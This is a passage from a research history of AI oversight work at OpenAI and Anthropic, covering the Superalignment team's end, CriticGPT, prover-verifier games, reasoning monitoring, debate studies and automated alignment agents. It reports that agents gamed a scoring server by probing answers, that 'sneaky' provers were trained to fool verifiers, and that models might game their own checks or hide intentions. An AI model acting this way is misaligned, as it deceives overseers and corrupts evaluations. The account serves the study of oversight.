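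Later work has supported both the promise and the caveats. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a mathematical analysis, traced the main limits to the quality of the weak teacher and the training objective, and warned against training the student for too long on weak labels. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents did a small version of the job OpenAI had planned for its automated researcher. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better weak-to-strong methods on two small open models. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap in seven days, and the agents recovered 97% after five more days. But their best method gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

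OpenAI's leaders had none of this later evidence in the spring of 2024. They had one substantial paper, with a striking result on language benchmarks and a poor one on reward modelling.

### From the board crisis to the dissolution

On 17 November 2023, a month before the paper appeared, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Fortune (2023) quoted the board's complaint that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news. He changed sides after most of OpenAI's staff rebelled. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that by 20 November he was expressing deep regret and threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board.

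Sutskever also stopped running the Superalignment team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an investigation for Fortune, cites people familiar with the team who said that he never came back to work after the crisis and had no access to the team's research. They denied other reports that he was still leading the team remotely. Leike was in practice its only leader from late November.

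The team then lost researchers. In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, two of the main contributors to the weak-to-strong paper, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner later disputed this account. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned after losing trust in its leaders to responsibly handle AGI (AI about as capable as a person). Kahn counted at least six safety researchers, besides Sutskever and Leike, who left over several months, though they came from different teams.

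Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May (Metz 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). Leike resigned the same week and explained why on 17 May, in posts covered by CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns*. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time. He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the previous few months and had sometimes struggled to get compute.

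Less than a year into the four-year project, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

### The refused compute requests

Four days after Leike's posts, Kahn reported that OpenAI had never given the team anything close to the promised 20%, citing about half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work. They said that each team had a regular chip budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and that researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity for new projects between reviews. According to the sources, Superalignment's regular budget was far below 20%, and OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its flex requests.

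The same sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and that others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati replied to Kahn, and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied publicly to Leike's posts. They thanked him and wrote that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work as its models grew more powerful. Kahn quotes nothing from their reply about the 20% pledge.

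It is hard to prove that OpenAI broke the pledge, because nobody had defined it. One source said the team never learned whether it meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the compute coming in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI could not have broken the pledge after only ten months. The refused requests are better evidence of the company's priorities. If the sources are right, the team had experiments it wanted to run, and executives preferred to use the chips for something else. One source said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

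The evidence has weaknesses. The half a dozen people knew the same team and may have heard about the refusals from one another, so their accounts may not be independent. Kahn also gives no figures for how often OpenAI refused other teams. Chips were scarce across the industry, and every research group at OpenAI may have felt short of them. Leike's public statement supports the claim of a shortage but doesn't mention the 20% or any particular refusal.

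OpenAI had publicly pledged compute to the problem this team worked on. It could easily have said it was keeping the pledge, and a budget table would have settled the question. Its silence does not prove that it broke the pledge, since companies often ignore questions about internal budgets, but OpenAI has not rebutted the anonymous account.

### What former staff could say

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in OpenAI, or both. OpenAI's exit agreements gave them good reason. On 17 May, the day Leike posted his criticism, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed (reproduced in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all the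 equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him admitting that the provision should never have been in any document and saying that he hadn't known about it. But the threat could still have kept people quiet, because employees couldn't have known that OpenAI wouldn't carry it out.

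On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units". According to Bloomberg, it also released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company, so some may have remained bound.

These agreements make Sutskever's farewell post weak evidence that he was satisfied with how OpenAI had treated the team. In the post, reproduced by Fortune (2024), he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", but he wrote this nine days before OpenAI withdrew its threat. He also gave a much harsher account in court two years later. Leike's criticism deserves more weight, because he published it while OpenAI's terms still gave departing staff a financial reason to keep quiet.

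The agreements also distort the record, because people could say under their own names that OpenAI had treated the team fairly but might lose a fortune by saying it hadn't. But readers cannot tell whether an anonymous source was close to the compute decisions or had a personal grievance against one of the executives.

### The leadership conflict and the competition for chips

Sutskever's conflict with Altman began before the Superalignment team existed. In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year before Altman's firing, which he called a "Hail Mary" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). That dates his worries to late 2022, more than six months before the team's launch. He had also compiled a 52-page document on Altman's alleged dishonesty, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent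 a year gathering proof* (2026). He testified that Altman's conduct did not help any grand goal, including the creation of safe AGI.

This account is mainly about whether colleagues could trust Altman, but others described a dispute over money and speed. The day after the firing, Fortune (2023) cited Bloomberg's anonymous sources, who said that Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how fast to commercialise AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Sutskever's doctoral supervisor, said in 2024 that people like Sutskever wanted significant resources for safety and that people like Altman, who were interested in profits, didn't. Hinton had never worked at OpenAI, so this was an informed outsider's opinion.

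The timing of the compute shortage helps to separate the two explanations. If the leadership conflict had caused the whole shortage, the team should have had enough chips until November 2023. If competition from products had caused all of it, Sutskever's loss of influence should have made no difference. Five of Kahn's sources said the problems got worse after the crisis, but another objected that they had troubled the team from the beginning. Both accounts can be true. OpenAI seems never to have given the team's requests high priority, and the team then lost the one person who, according to the sources, had enough standing to argue for them.

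Sutskever might have left in any case. In an October 2025 deposition, reported in Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*, he said he had "a big new vision", which became his next company, Safe Superintelligence. He did not blame a lack of chips in that remark. Leike did blame a lack of chips, but he soon joined Anthropic to continue similar research, so he had evidently not lost faith in the work.

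The departures alone don't explain why OpenAI closed the team. When Irving and Christiano left a few years earlier, OpenAI brought in Leike and kept its alignment team. In May 2024 it still had about 25 Superalignment researchers and could have put someone else in charge. It named John Schulman, another of its founders, scientific lead for alignment but did not keep the team together under him.

### Whether the work spread or stopped

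OpenAI said it had not stopped the work, and told Bloomberg at the time that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. There is a reasonable case for integration, because a separate safety team can easily write papers that the people training the models never use. Researchers who work alongside those people can test oversight methods on real systems and may notice problems sooner. The 2023 announcement had also said that many teams would have to contribute, and OpenAI had other staff working on the safety of current models.

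Altman and Brockman made a similar argument in their reply to Leike. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn read this as a move towards testing models already in development and away from theoretical work on making future ones safe. If so, the change affected the research itself as well as the reporting lines, because the Superalignment team existed to study systems that nobody had built yet. A researcher on a product team with a launch in six weeks will find it hard to justify a month of experiments on a problem that might arise in 2027.

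Moving the researchers also ended their joint claim on compute. Before May 2024, people could at least ask whether one team had received its share of the 20%. Afterwards, OpenAI could count almost any safety-related computing towards the pledge, and outsiders had no way to check. The staff and some of their research questions remained, but the program lost its shared budget, its leaders and its deadline. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI again folded safety work into its research organisation in July 2026.

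### Why the team ended

Neither side cited research results as a reason for closing the team. Leike called the research crucial and complained that it was becoming harder to do. Altman and Brockman said that empirical understanding should guide safety work. This may have been a polite way of saying that they expected little from Superalignment, but they didn't mention any failed experiment. There is no sign that any executive looked at the 10% recovered on ChatGPT reward modelling and concluded that the method would not help the company's products soon. That result would also have been a poor reason to dissolve a team that worked on interpretability and adversarial testing as well.

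Timelines for superintelligence were decisive in creating the team but probably not in ending it, since nobody involved said that superintelligence had become more distant. Short timelines may even have worsened the shortage of chips by giving OpenAI a reason to use more of them to build the next model.

The departures of Sutskever and Leike were probably a decisive cause, because OpenAI would have been unlikely to close the team in May 2024 if they had still been running it. Commercial priorities were probably decisive too, since they contributed to Leike's resignation, and a company that put the team's research first could have found it a new leader and more chips. The evidence for this second cause is weaker, because much of it comes from anonymous sources and OpenAI has not published the compute budgets needed to check their claims.

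## Oversight research at OpenAI since mid-2024

In June and July 2024, shortly after OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, former members published two papers on oversight. Much of the work came before the dissolution, since collecting the data for one paper took several months, so the papers are poor evidence that the research outlived the team. OpenAI's publications in 2025 and 2026 are better evidence, as is who was still there to do the work.

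### Critics that look for bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, extended OpenAI's 2022 work on self-critique to real programming tasks. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to read a question and ChatGPT's answer, usually a short piece of Python code, and comment on the parts that looked wrong. The training had four steps:

1. Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert subtle bugs, and wrote down what each bug was.
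2. They checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, so that the bugs weren't too easy.
3. They rated several critiques of the altered code.
4. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the ratings, then trained CriticGPT to score well on it.

Contractors who didn't know what was wrong with the code might have preferred a confident, well-written critique that missed the problem. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse.

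The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that helped train ChatGPT. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. Raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's critiques more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs and 63% of the time on code with ChatGPT's own mistakes. The margin may have been smaller for ChatGPT's own mistakes because they were easier for people to see, as a person had already caught each one.

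CriticGPT also checked ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second reviewers without critiques did so in 6% of cases. Some of the difference may come from selection, since the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

People who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than people who worked alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did on its own but reported fewer imaginary ones. The researchers didn't test whether training on these reviews would make ChatGPT write better code, because the experiment would have cost too much.

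### Solutions that a weaker model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that when they rewarded a model only for getting primary school maths problems right, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

The researchers' remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. They told the prover to be either "helpful", and write correct solutions, or "sneaky", and write incorrect ones. In both roles it had to convince the verifier. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the prover then trained against it. If $s$ is the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem,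 the prover's reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } s > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -s & \text{if } s > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } s \le 0 \end{cases}$$

For example, a wrong solution that scores 0.8 above average gives a sneaky prover a reward of 0.8 and a helpful prover a reward of -0.8. The next verifier trains on solutions like this one, so it learns from errors the previous verifier missed.

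After several rounds of training, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy for people to check as the original model's, and many more of them were correct. A model trained only to be correct still solved more problems. The researchers called this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

The verifier also became harder to fool. The method worked with verifiers pretrained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but gave poor results with a verifier ten times smaller than the smallest of these and with one as large as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it.

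The verifier lacked ability rather than information, like the judges in OpenAI's physics debates. But the researchers needed problems with known answers, and they tried only easy maths. Their test of whether sneaky solutions also fool people was a pilot study with design flaws.

### The departures of 2024

By the end of August 2024, at least four of the six people who wrote the prover-verifier paper had left OpenAI: Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Harri Edwards, Yuri Burda and Jan Leike, who had gone to Anthropic. Of the six who wrote the CriticGPT paper, only Leike had left by the time it came out.

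Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who had resigned that April, gave the best-known figure for the wider losses. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. These are one former employee's estimates, made four months after he left, and they cover more than the Superalignment team. Goldman also named eight people who had left, including Collin Burns, who led the weak-to-strong paper, and Jeff Wu, who led the work on book summaries. John Schulman, whom OpenAI had made scientific lead for alignment in May, left for Anthropic in August.

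Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI became more commercial, but he could not speak for all of them. He said some who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

### Code review as oversight

Maja Trębacz, who had co-written the CriticGPT paper, was one of those who stayed. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (December 2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues described an automatic code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its coding agent. They wrote that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but wasn't suitable for practical use. CriticGPT was given only a short piece of code, whereas the new reviewer can search a whole codebase and run programs. In a talk on the same work, Trębacz called it "scalable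 oversight in practice".

The Codex team collaborated on the research, and OpenAI sells the reviewer as part of Codex. By October 2025 the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) a day, as well as all of OpenAI's own. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

Commercial use also affected the design. CriticGPT's developers had found that a critic which makes more claims catches more bugs but also invents more. Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They wanted comments with a high expected value, which they calculated in effect as

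$$pB - V - (1 - p)F$$

where $p$ is the chance that the comment is right, $B$ is the cost of the bug it would prevent, $V$ is the cost of having a person check it, and $F$ is the damage done by a false alarm. Suppose a bug would cost an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes and a false alarm does a further twenty minutes' worth of damage. A comment that is 70% likely to be right is then worth 26 minutes, while one that is 20% likely to be right loses 14. The reviewer should therefore keep most faint suspicions to itself. That is sensible for ordinary bugs, but it could help a model that was deliberately hiding a flaw. OpenAI uses separate, more sensitive checks when it trains its coding models.

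The reviewer and the code-writing agent are the same underlying model, which is a concern given what happened when the prover and verifier were equally large. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledged that the model might learn to game its own checks. To look for this, they compared how often programmers acted on the reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% for code written entirely by Codex and 53% for code written by people. They concluded that the reviewer was similarly effective on both. This is weak evidence, because neither figure counts flaws the reviewer missed.

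Some of OpenAI's other recent safety work is similarly practical. Its alignment blog, *Research and Releases*, describes a method for finding the conversations most worth including in safety tests. In November 2026 the company announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on its *Safety* page.

### Reading models' reasoning

OpenAI's largest commitment in oversight research is monitoring the reasoning that models write while they work through a problem. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), called this the company's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment training has worked. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning, so that training gives a model no direct incentive to hide anything in it.

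This is nearly the opposite of the prover-verifier method, which trains a model to make its reasoning easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues had warned that this training might encourage a model to hide its intentions, and suggested having a second model rewrite the reasoning for human readers. Reading a model's reasoning also serves a different purpose from debate and critiques. It can reveal that the model plans to cheat, while debate and critiques are meant to help a person decide whether a difficult answer is right.

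Monitoring developed alongside OpenAI's reasoning models and influenced how the company sold them. According to Pachocki, OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first such product, from users mainly to avoid future pressure to supervise that reasoning. He now considers monitoring critical but increasingly unreliable, and says OpenAI is working on ways to strengthen it.

### The teams that came afterwards

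OpenAI has had several other safety teams since 2024, but none took over Superalignment's job. The AGI Readiness team, which OpenAI disbanded in October 2024, worked on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Gizmodo suggested that the Mission Alignment team was Superalignment's successor, but Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's purpose was to promote the company's mission and that it had seven employees when OpenAI broke it up in early 2026.

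The Preparedness team's main job was to assess whether OpenAI's models had abilities that could cause catastrophes, not to develop better ways of judging a model's work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it, but said that separate leaders for areas such as cybersecurity and biology all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

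OpenAI still has a head of alignment, Mia Glaese. In July 2026 it also put its safety teams under Glaese, and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. WIRED quoted a memo in which the chief research officer, Mark Chen, linked the reorganisation to faster training and shorter release cycles. A month later, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the alignment teams for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization".

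Chen's explanation, given at the time, is evidence that the pace of releases influenced the structure. It doesn't show that alignment research shrank, and closer contact with model training may have given safety staff more influence. For example, after OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the company paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards.

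### From alignment researcher to AI researcher

The Superalignment plan's central idea, a machine that does research, is now a priority for the whole company. The Information reported that in autumn 2025 OpenAI said it expected AI systems to work at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and to do more advanced AI research by March 2028.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached the intern goal. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still set the priorities and had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Fortune (2026)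 described the system planned for 2028 as one that could set its own research questions.

| | 2023 plan | September 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| System | Automated alignment researcher | Automated AI researcher |
| Purpose | Align more capable successors | Advance both deep learning and alignment |
| Target date | Mid-2027, for solving the core alignment problems | March 2028, for building the system |
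| Who leads the work | Superalignment team | OpenAI's research organisation |

In 2023 OpenAI's reason for building an automated researcher was alignment, but in 2026 it wrote that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". This matters because a system that speeds up capabilities and safety research equally doesn't help safety catch up. OpenAI acknowledged that it can't assume safety will keep pace, and that it doesn't yet know how to make fully self-improving AI safe.

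Pachocki gave two reasons for focusing on self-improving AI. The first was that he believes it is the only way to stay at the frontier of AI research. The second, which was closer to the 2023 plan, was alignment research. He listed working with the automated researcher on alignment as part of OpenAI's first priority, and said the urgency of this work was one reason the company wasn't putting more effort into mathematics. He also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

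### What survived

Of the team's methods, model-written critique has the clearest successor. OpenAI does not appear to have built anything comparable on the prover-verifier games, and Pachocki doesn't mention debate or weak-to-strong training in his account of its alignment work. Some of the team stayed, but most of its best-known members left. OpenAI no longer seems to have a dedicated budget for this work. It did not reserve a share of its computing for alignment in either of its September 2026 statements, although Pachocki says the company invests heavily in alignment.

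Commercial priorities were probably decisive in shaping the research that continued, because critique became a lasting part of a coding product. Personnel probably mattered too, since most of the people who worked on CriticGPT were still at OpenAI when their paper came out, while most of those who worked on the prover-verifier games soon left. Experimental results explain less, because they were promising in both projects. Shorter timelines help explain why OpenAI prioritized automated research, but not why it lacked a separate team, since they were the reason it created one in 2023.

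## Anthropic's oversight research, 2021 to 2026

Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, around the time OpenAI's human debates ended. Anthropic's oversight research began with people questioning an unreliable chatbot, and by 2026 it included AI agents that ran their own alignment experiments.

### Oversight in Anthropic's plan

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) listed scalable oversight as one of six areas of safety research. The company worried that people might misjudge a model's answers, and that they could not carefully judge the huge number of answers that training requires. It therefore saw no alternative to having AI systems partly supervise themselves or help people supervise them. It thought this "may be the most promising approach" to training systems that exceed human abilities and remain safe.

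If oversight worked well, models would appear aligned even in very hard tests, but a model that was only pretending to be aligned might too. Anthropic hoped to use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to tell the two apart.

Anthropic also used the term "scalable oversight" broadly. It described the main goal as getting models to understand human values better and act on them, and another founder, Jared Kaplan, described much the same goal in a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website. By that definition, making a chatbot more considerate could count as progress even if people could easily judge its answers themselves.

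The company expected AI to have an enormous impact, perhaps within a decade, and called its research plans "short-term bets" that it would change as it learned more. Debate was one of its projects at the time. It said methods for making models behave well are often, but not necessarily, economically valuable.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant at Anthropic to be harmless without any human labels for harmful answers. Their first stated motive was to use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems. People supplied a "constitution" of around ten written principles, and models did the rest:

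1. A model trained only to be helpful answered requests that people had written to provoke bad behaviour, such as how to hack into a neighbour's wifi.
2. It criticised its own answer in the light of a randomly chosen principle, then rewrote it. It repeated this step several times.
3. The researchers trained a model on the final versions.
4. The new model wrote pairs of answers to harmful requests, and a model chose the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle.
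5. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices, together with human judgments of helpfulness, and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Crowd workers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels. Part of this advantage may come from a change in the crowd workers' instructions. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowd workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so models trained on their labels learned to be evasive. For the new study, Anthropic told the workers comparing the assistants to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies.

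The method was commercially useful because training on human feedback usually takes tens of thousands of labels, and a company that decides it wants different behavior from its model has to collect new ones. With a constitution, it can rewrite a few sentences instead. Anthropic still uses a constitution to train Claude, the assistant it sells. In January 2026 it published *Claude's new constitution*, which replaced the list of principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways.

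Constitutional AI is a less ambitious form of oversight than debate. Most people can see that an answer helps someone break into a wifi network, so the AI labels mainly replaced work that people could have done. Bai and colleagues said that AI supervision would keep working only if the supervisor's abilities grew with those of the model it supervised and the supervisor stayed aligned. They tested neither condition on questions that people couldn't judge.

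### Questioning an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues ran a simple version of Cotra's sandwiching test at Anthropic in 2022. They chose two sets of multiple-choice questions that they expected both people and the model to answer poorly on their own. The first, MMLU, consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. The second, QuALITY, contains questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read a whole story.

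Participants could talk to a chatbot however they liked before answering. They learned to ask it for definitions and facts before asking about the question itself, and to request quotations they could look up in the story. On MMLU they often restarted the conversation and asked again, to see whether the chatbot would contradict itself.

| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
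| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the model together clearly did better than either alone, but worse than the experts. They were also overconfident. The weighted vote, which gave more influence to participants who were surer of their answers, reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but was right on only 81% of those. About 16 of its 22 mistakes therefore came with maximum confidence, and outside an experiment nobody would know which answers to check.

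Only five people worked on each set of questions, and the researchers excluded one from each group for doing too well without the model. One had scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY. Excluding them was reasonable for a sandwiching test, but it removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants saw the right answer after each question, which real supervisors could not. The chatbot's errors were ordinary mistakes, not deliberate deception.

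Bowman and colleagues called the method a trivial baseline and wanted trials of debate and other techniques. Their main achievement was to show that researchers could study oversight with 2022 models.

### Debates about short stories

Samuel Bowman also had a research group at New York University, and its first debate experiments failed. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about QuALITY stories. Judges had 90 seconds to look at the story and the arguments. Quotations the writers picked out made the judges more accurate, but the arguments did not. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a survey said they had mistrusted and ignored the arguments.

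The group suspected that debate needs replies to work, so for *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) it added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges did slightly worse with the arguments than without them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the same stories but changed the format. Most of the debaters belonged to the university's debate team. Judges could read only the short quotations from the story that debaters revealed, but they could question both sides for as many rounds as they wanted. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single person defended an answer that was wrong half the time. When that person defended a wrong answer, judges accepted it 40%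 of the time.

The researchers also scored judges on their confidence and speed. If $p$ is the probability a judge gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge asked for another round, the score was

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05t$$

A judge who says "50%" at the start and stops there scores -1. Judges averaged -0.89 after human debates, slightly better than guessing, and -1.24 after human consultancies, worse than if they had ignored the consultant.

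When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, in which GPT-4 argued alone. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended a right one. GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges, and adding an opponent helps little when judges can already spot false arguments.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made the AI debaters more persuasive. Four of the ten researchers were affiliated with Anthropic, including Bowman. For each turn, a model wrote 16 versions of its argument and another model chose the most convincing. Software marked which quotations came from the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, compared with 78% after consultancies and 60% when they saw only the question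 and the possible answers.

| Study | Who argued | Who judged | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Hired writers | People with the story | 74.8% | – | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People without the story | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People without the story | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | People without the story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
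| Khan and colleagues | Models | Models without the story | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also found, using model judges, that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. Debate can keep working as models improve only if this trend holds.

The 2022 and 2024 results are more compatible than they seem, because they measured debate against different alternatives. Parrish and colleagues compared it with letting judges look things up in the story, while the later studies compared it mainly with relying on one untrustworthy adviser. Debate can be better than the adviser and still no better than five minutes of checking. The 2022 comparison is the relevant one if the official with the bridge report can consult the inspection records directly.

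All of these experiments relied on information asymmetry, and in the later ones judges could trust that the quotations were genuine. This probably left debaters little opportunity to use obfuscated arguments, the problem that had made OpenAI's physics debates fail. Judges also had no prior opinions about the stories, an advantage that *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) removed by asking people about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after AI debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies.

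### The former OpenAI researchers

Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic from OpenAI in 2024, and Kirchner, who had led the work on prover-verifier games, moved there too. They brought much of the Superalignment agenda to Anthropic, which already had an oversight program.

That agenda is easy to recognise in Anthropic's 2026 research. Leike and Kirchner worked on a study in which AI agents tried to improve weak-to-strong training, and Kirchner worked on a larger follow-up that cites the Superalignment plan. Anthropic also pursued other approaches. Its Alignment Science Blog describes a way to train models to report behaviours they have learned, and a study that compared teams of AI agents with agents working alone.

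### Agents that search for better training methods

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on OpenAI's weak-to-strong problem. The weak teacher had half a billion parameters, the student had four billion, and their main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

Each agent could propose ideas, write code and train models in its own workspace. The agents shared findings on a forum and sent their predictions to a server, which returned the share of the performance gap they had recovered. Each also received a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as interpretability or giving some training examples more weight. Without different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress. A fixed workflow also hurt their results,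 because it stopped them from running a small test before committing to an idea.

After 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000, the agents recovered 97% of the gap. Two researchers who had tuned four existing methods recovered 23%. The agents had some advantages, since they could use the researchers' code and invent new methods instead of tuning old ones.

One method they invented recovered 75% of the gap by discarding doubtful labels. The student model represents each example as a list of numbers, and similar examples have similar lists. A label is more likely to be right if the teacher gave the same label to the example's closest neighbours. The method combined this check with three others and trained the student only on the best half of the examples.

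The agents also found shortcuts that none of the researchers had predicted:

- In maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and told the student to choose it without consulting the teacher.
- In coding, where the task was to predict whether a program worked, agents ran the program to find out.
- Some agents trained many copies of a model with different random starting values and kept the one that happened to score best.
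- Agents also changed a single answer, resubmitted their predictions and watched the score. If it went up, the new answer was right.

Anthropic said it had detected and disqualified such entries. But every agent could check its score without limit, so even without cheating, the agents would tend to favour methods that happened to suit these test questions.

The results on new tasks are therefore more informative than the 97% figure. The researchers adjusted only the best method's numerical settings for these tasks, and it recovered 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding. The second-best method recovered 75% in maths and made coding performance worse.

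According to Anthropic's summary, the inconclusive trial on Claude Sonnet 4, which produced a gain of half a point, used the agents' most effective method. Wen and colleagues, however, report that the trial used a method that had recovered 78% of the gap, so the top-scoring method may never have been tested on a commercial model.

### Ten kinds of bad behaviour

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents on a more practical task. Teams of five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise).

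The researchers used three to five tests for each kind of behaviour. On each test, they measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covered:

$$c = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which rewards balanced improvement. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three tests scores 43% overall, and a method that makes no progress on one of them scores zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers hid one further test for each behaviour from them entirely. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

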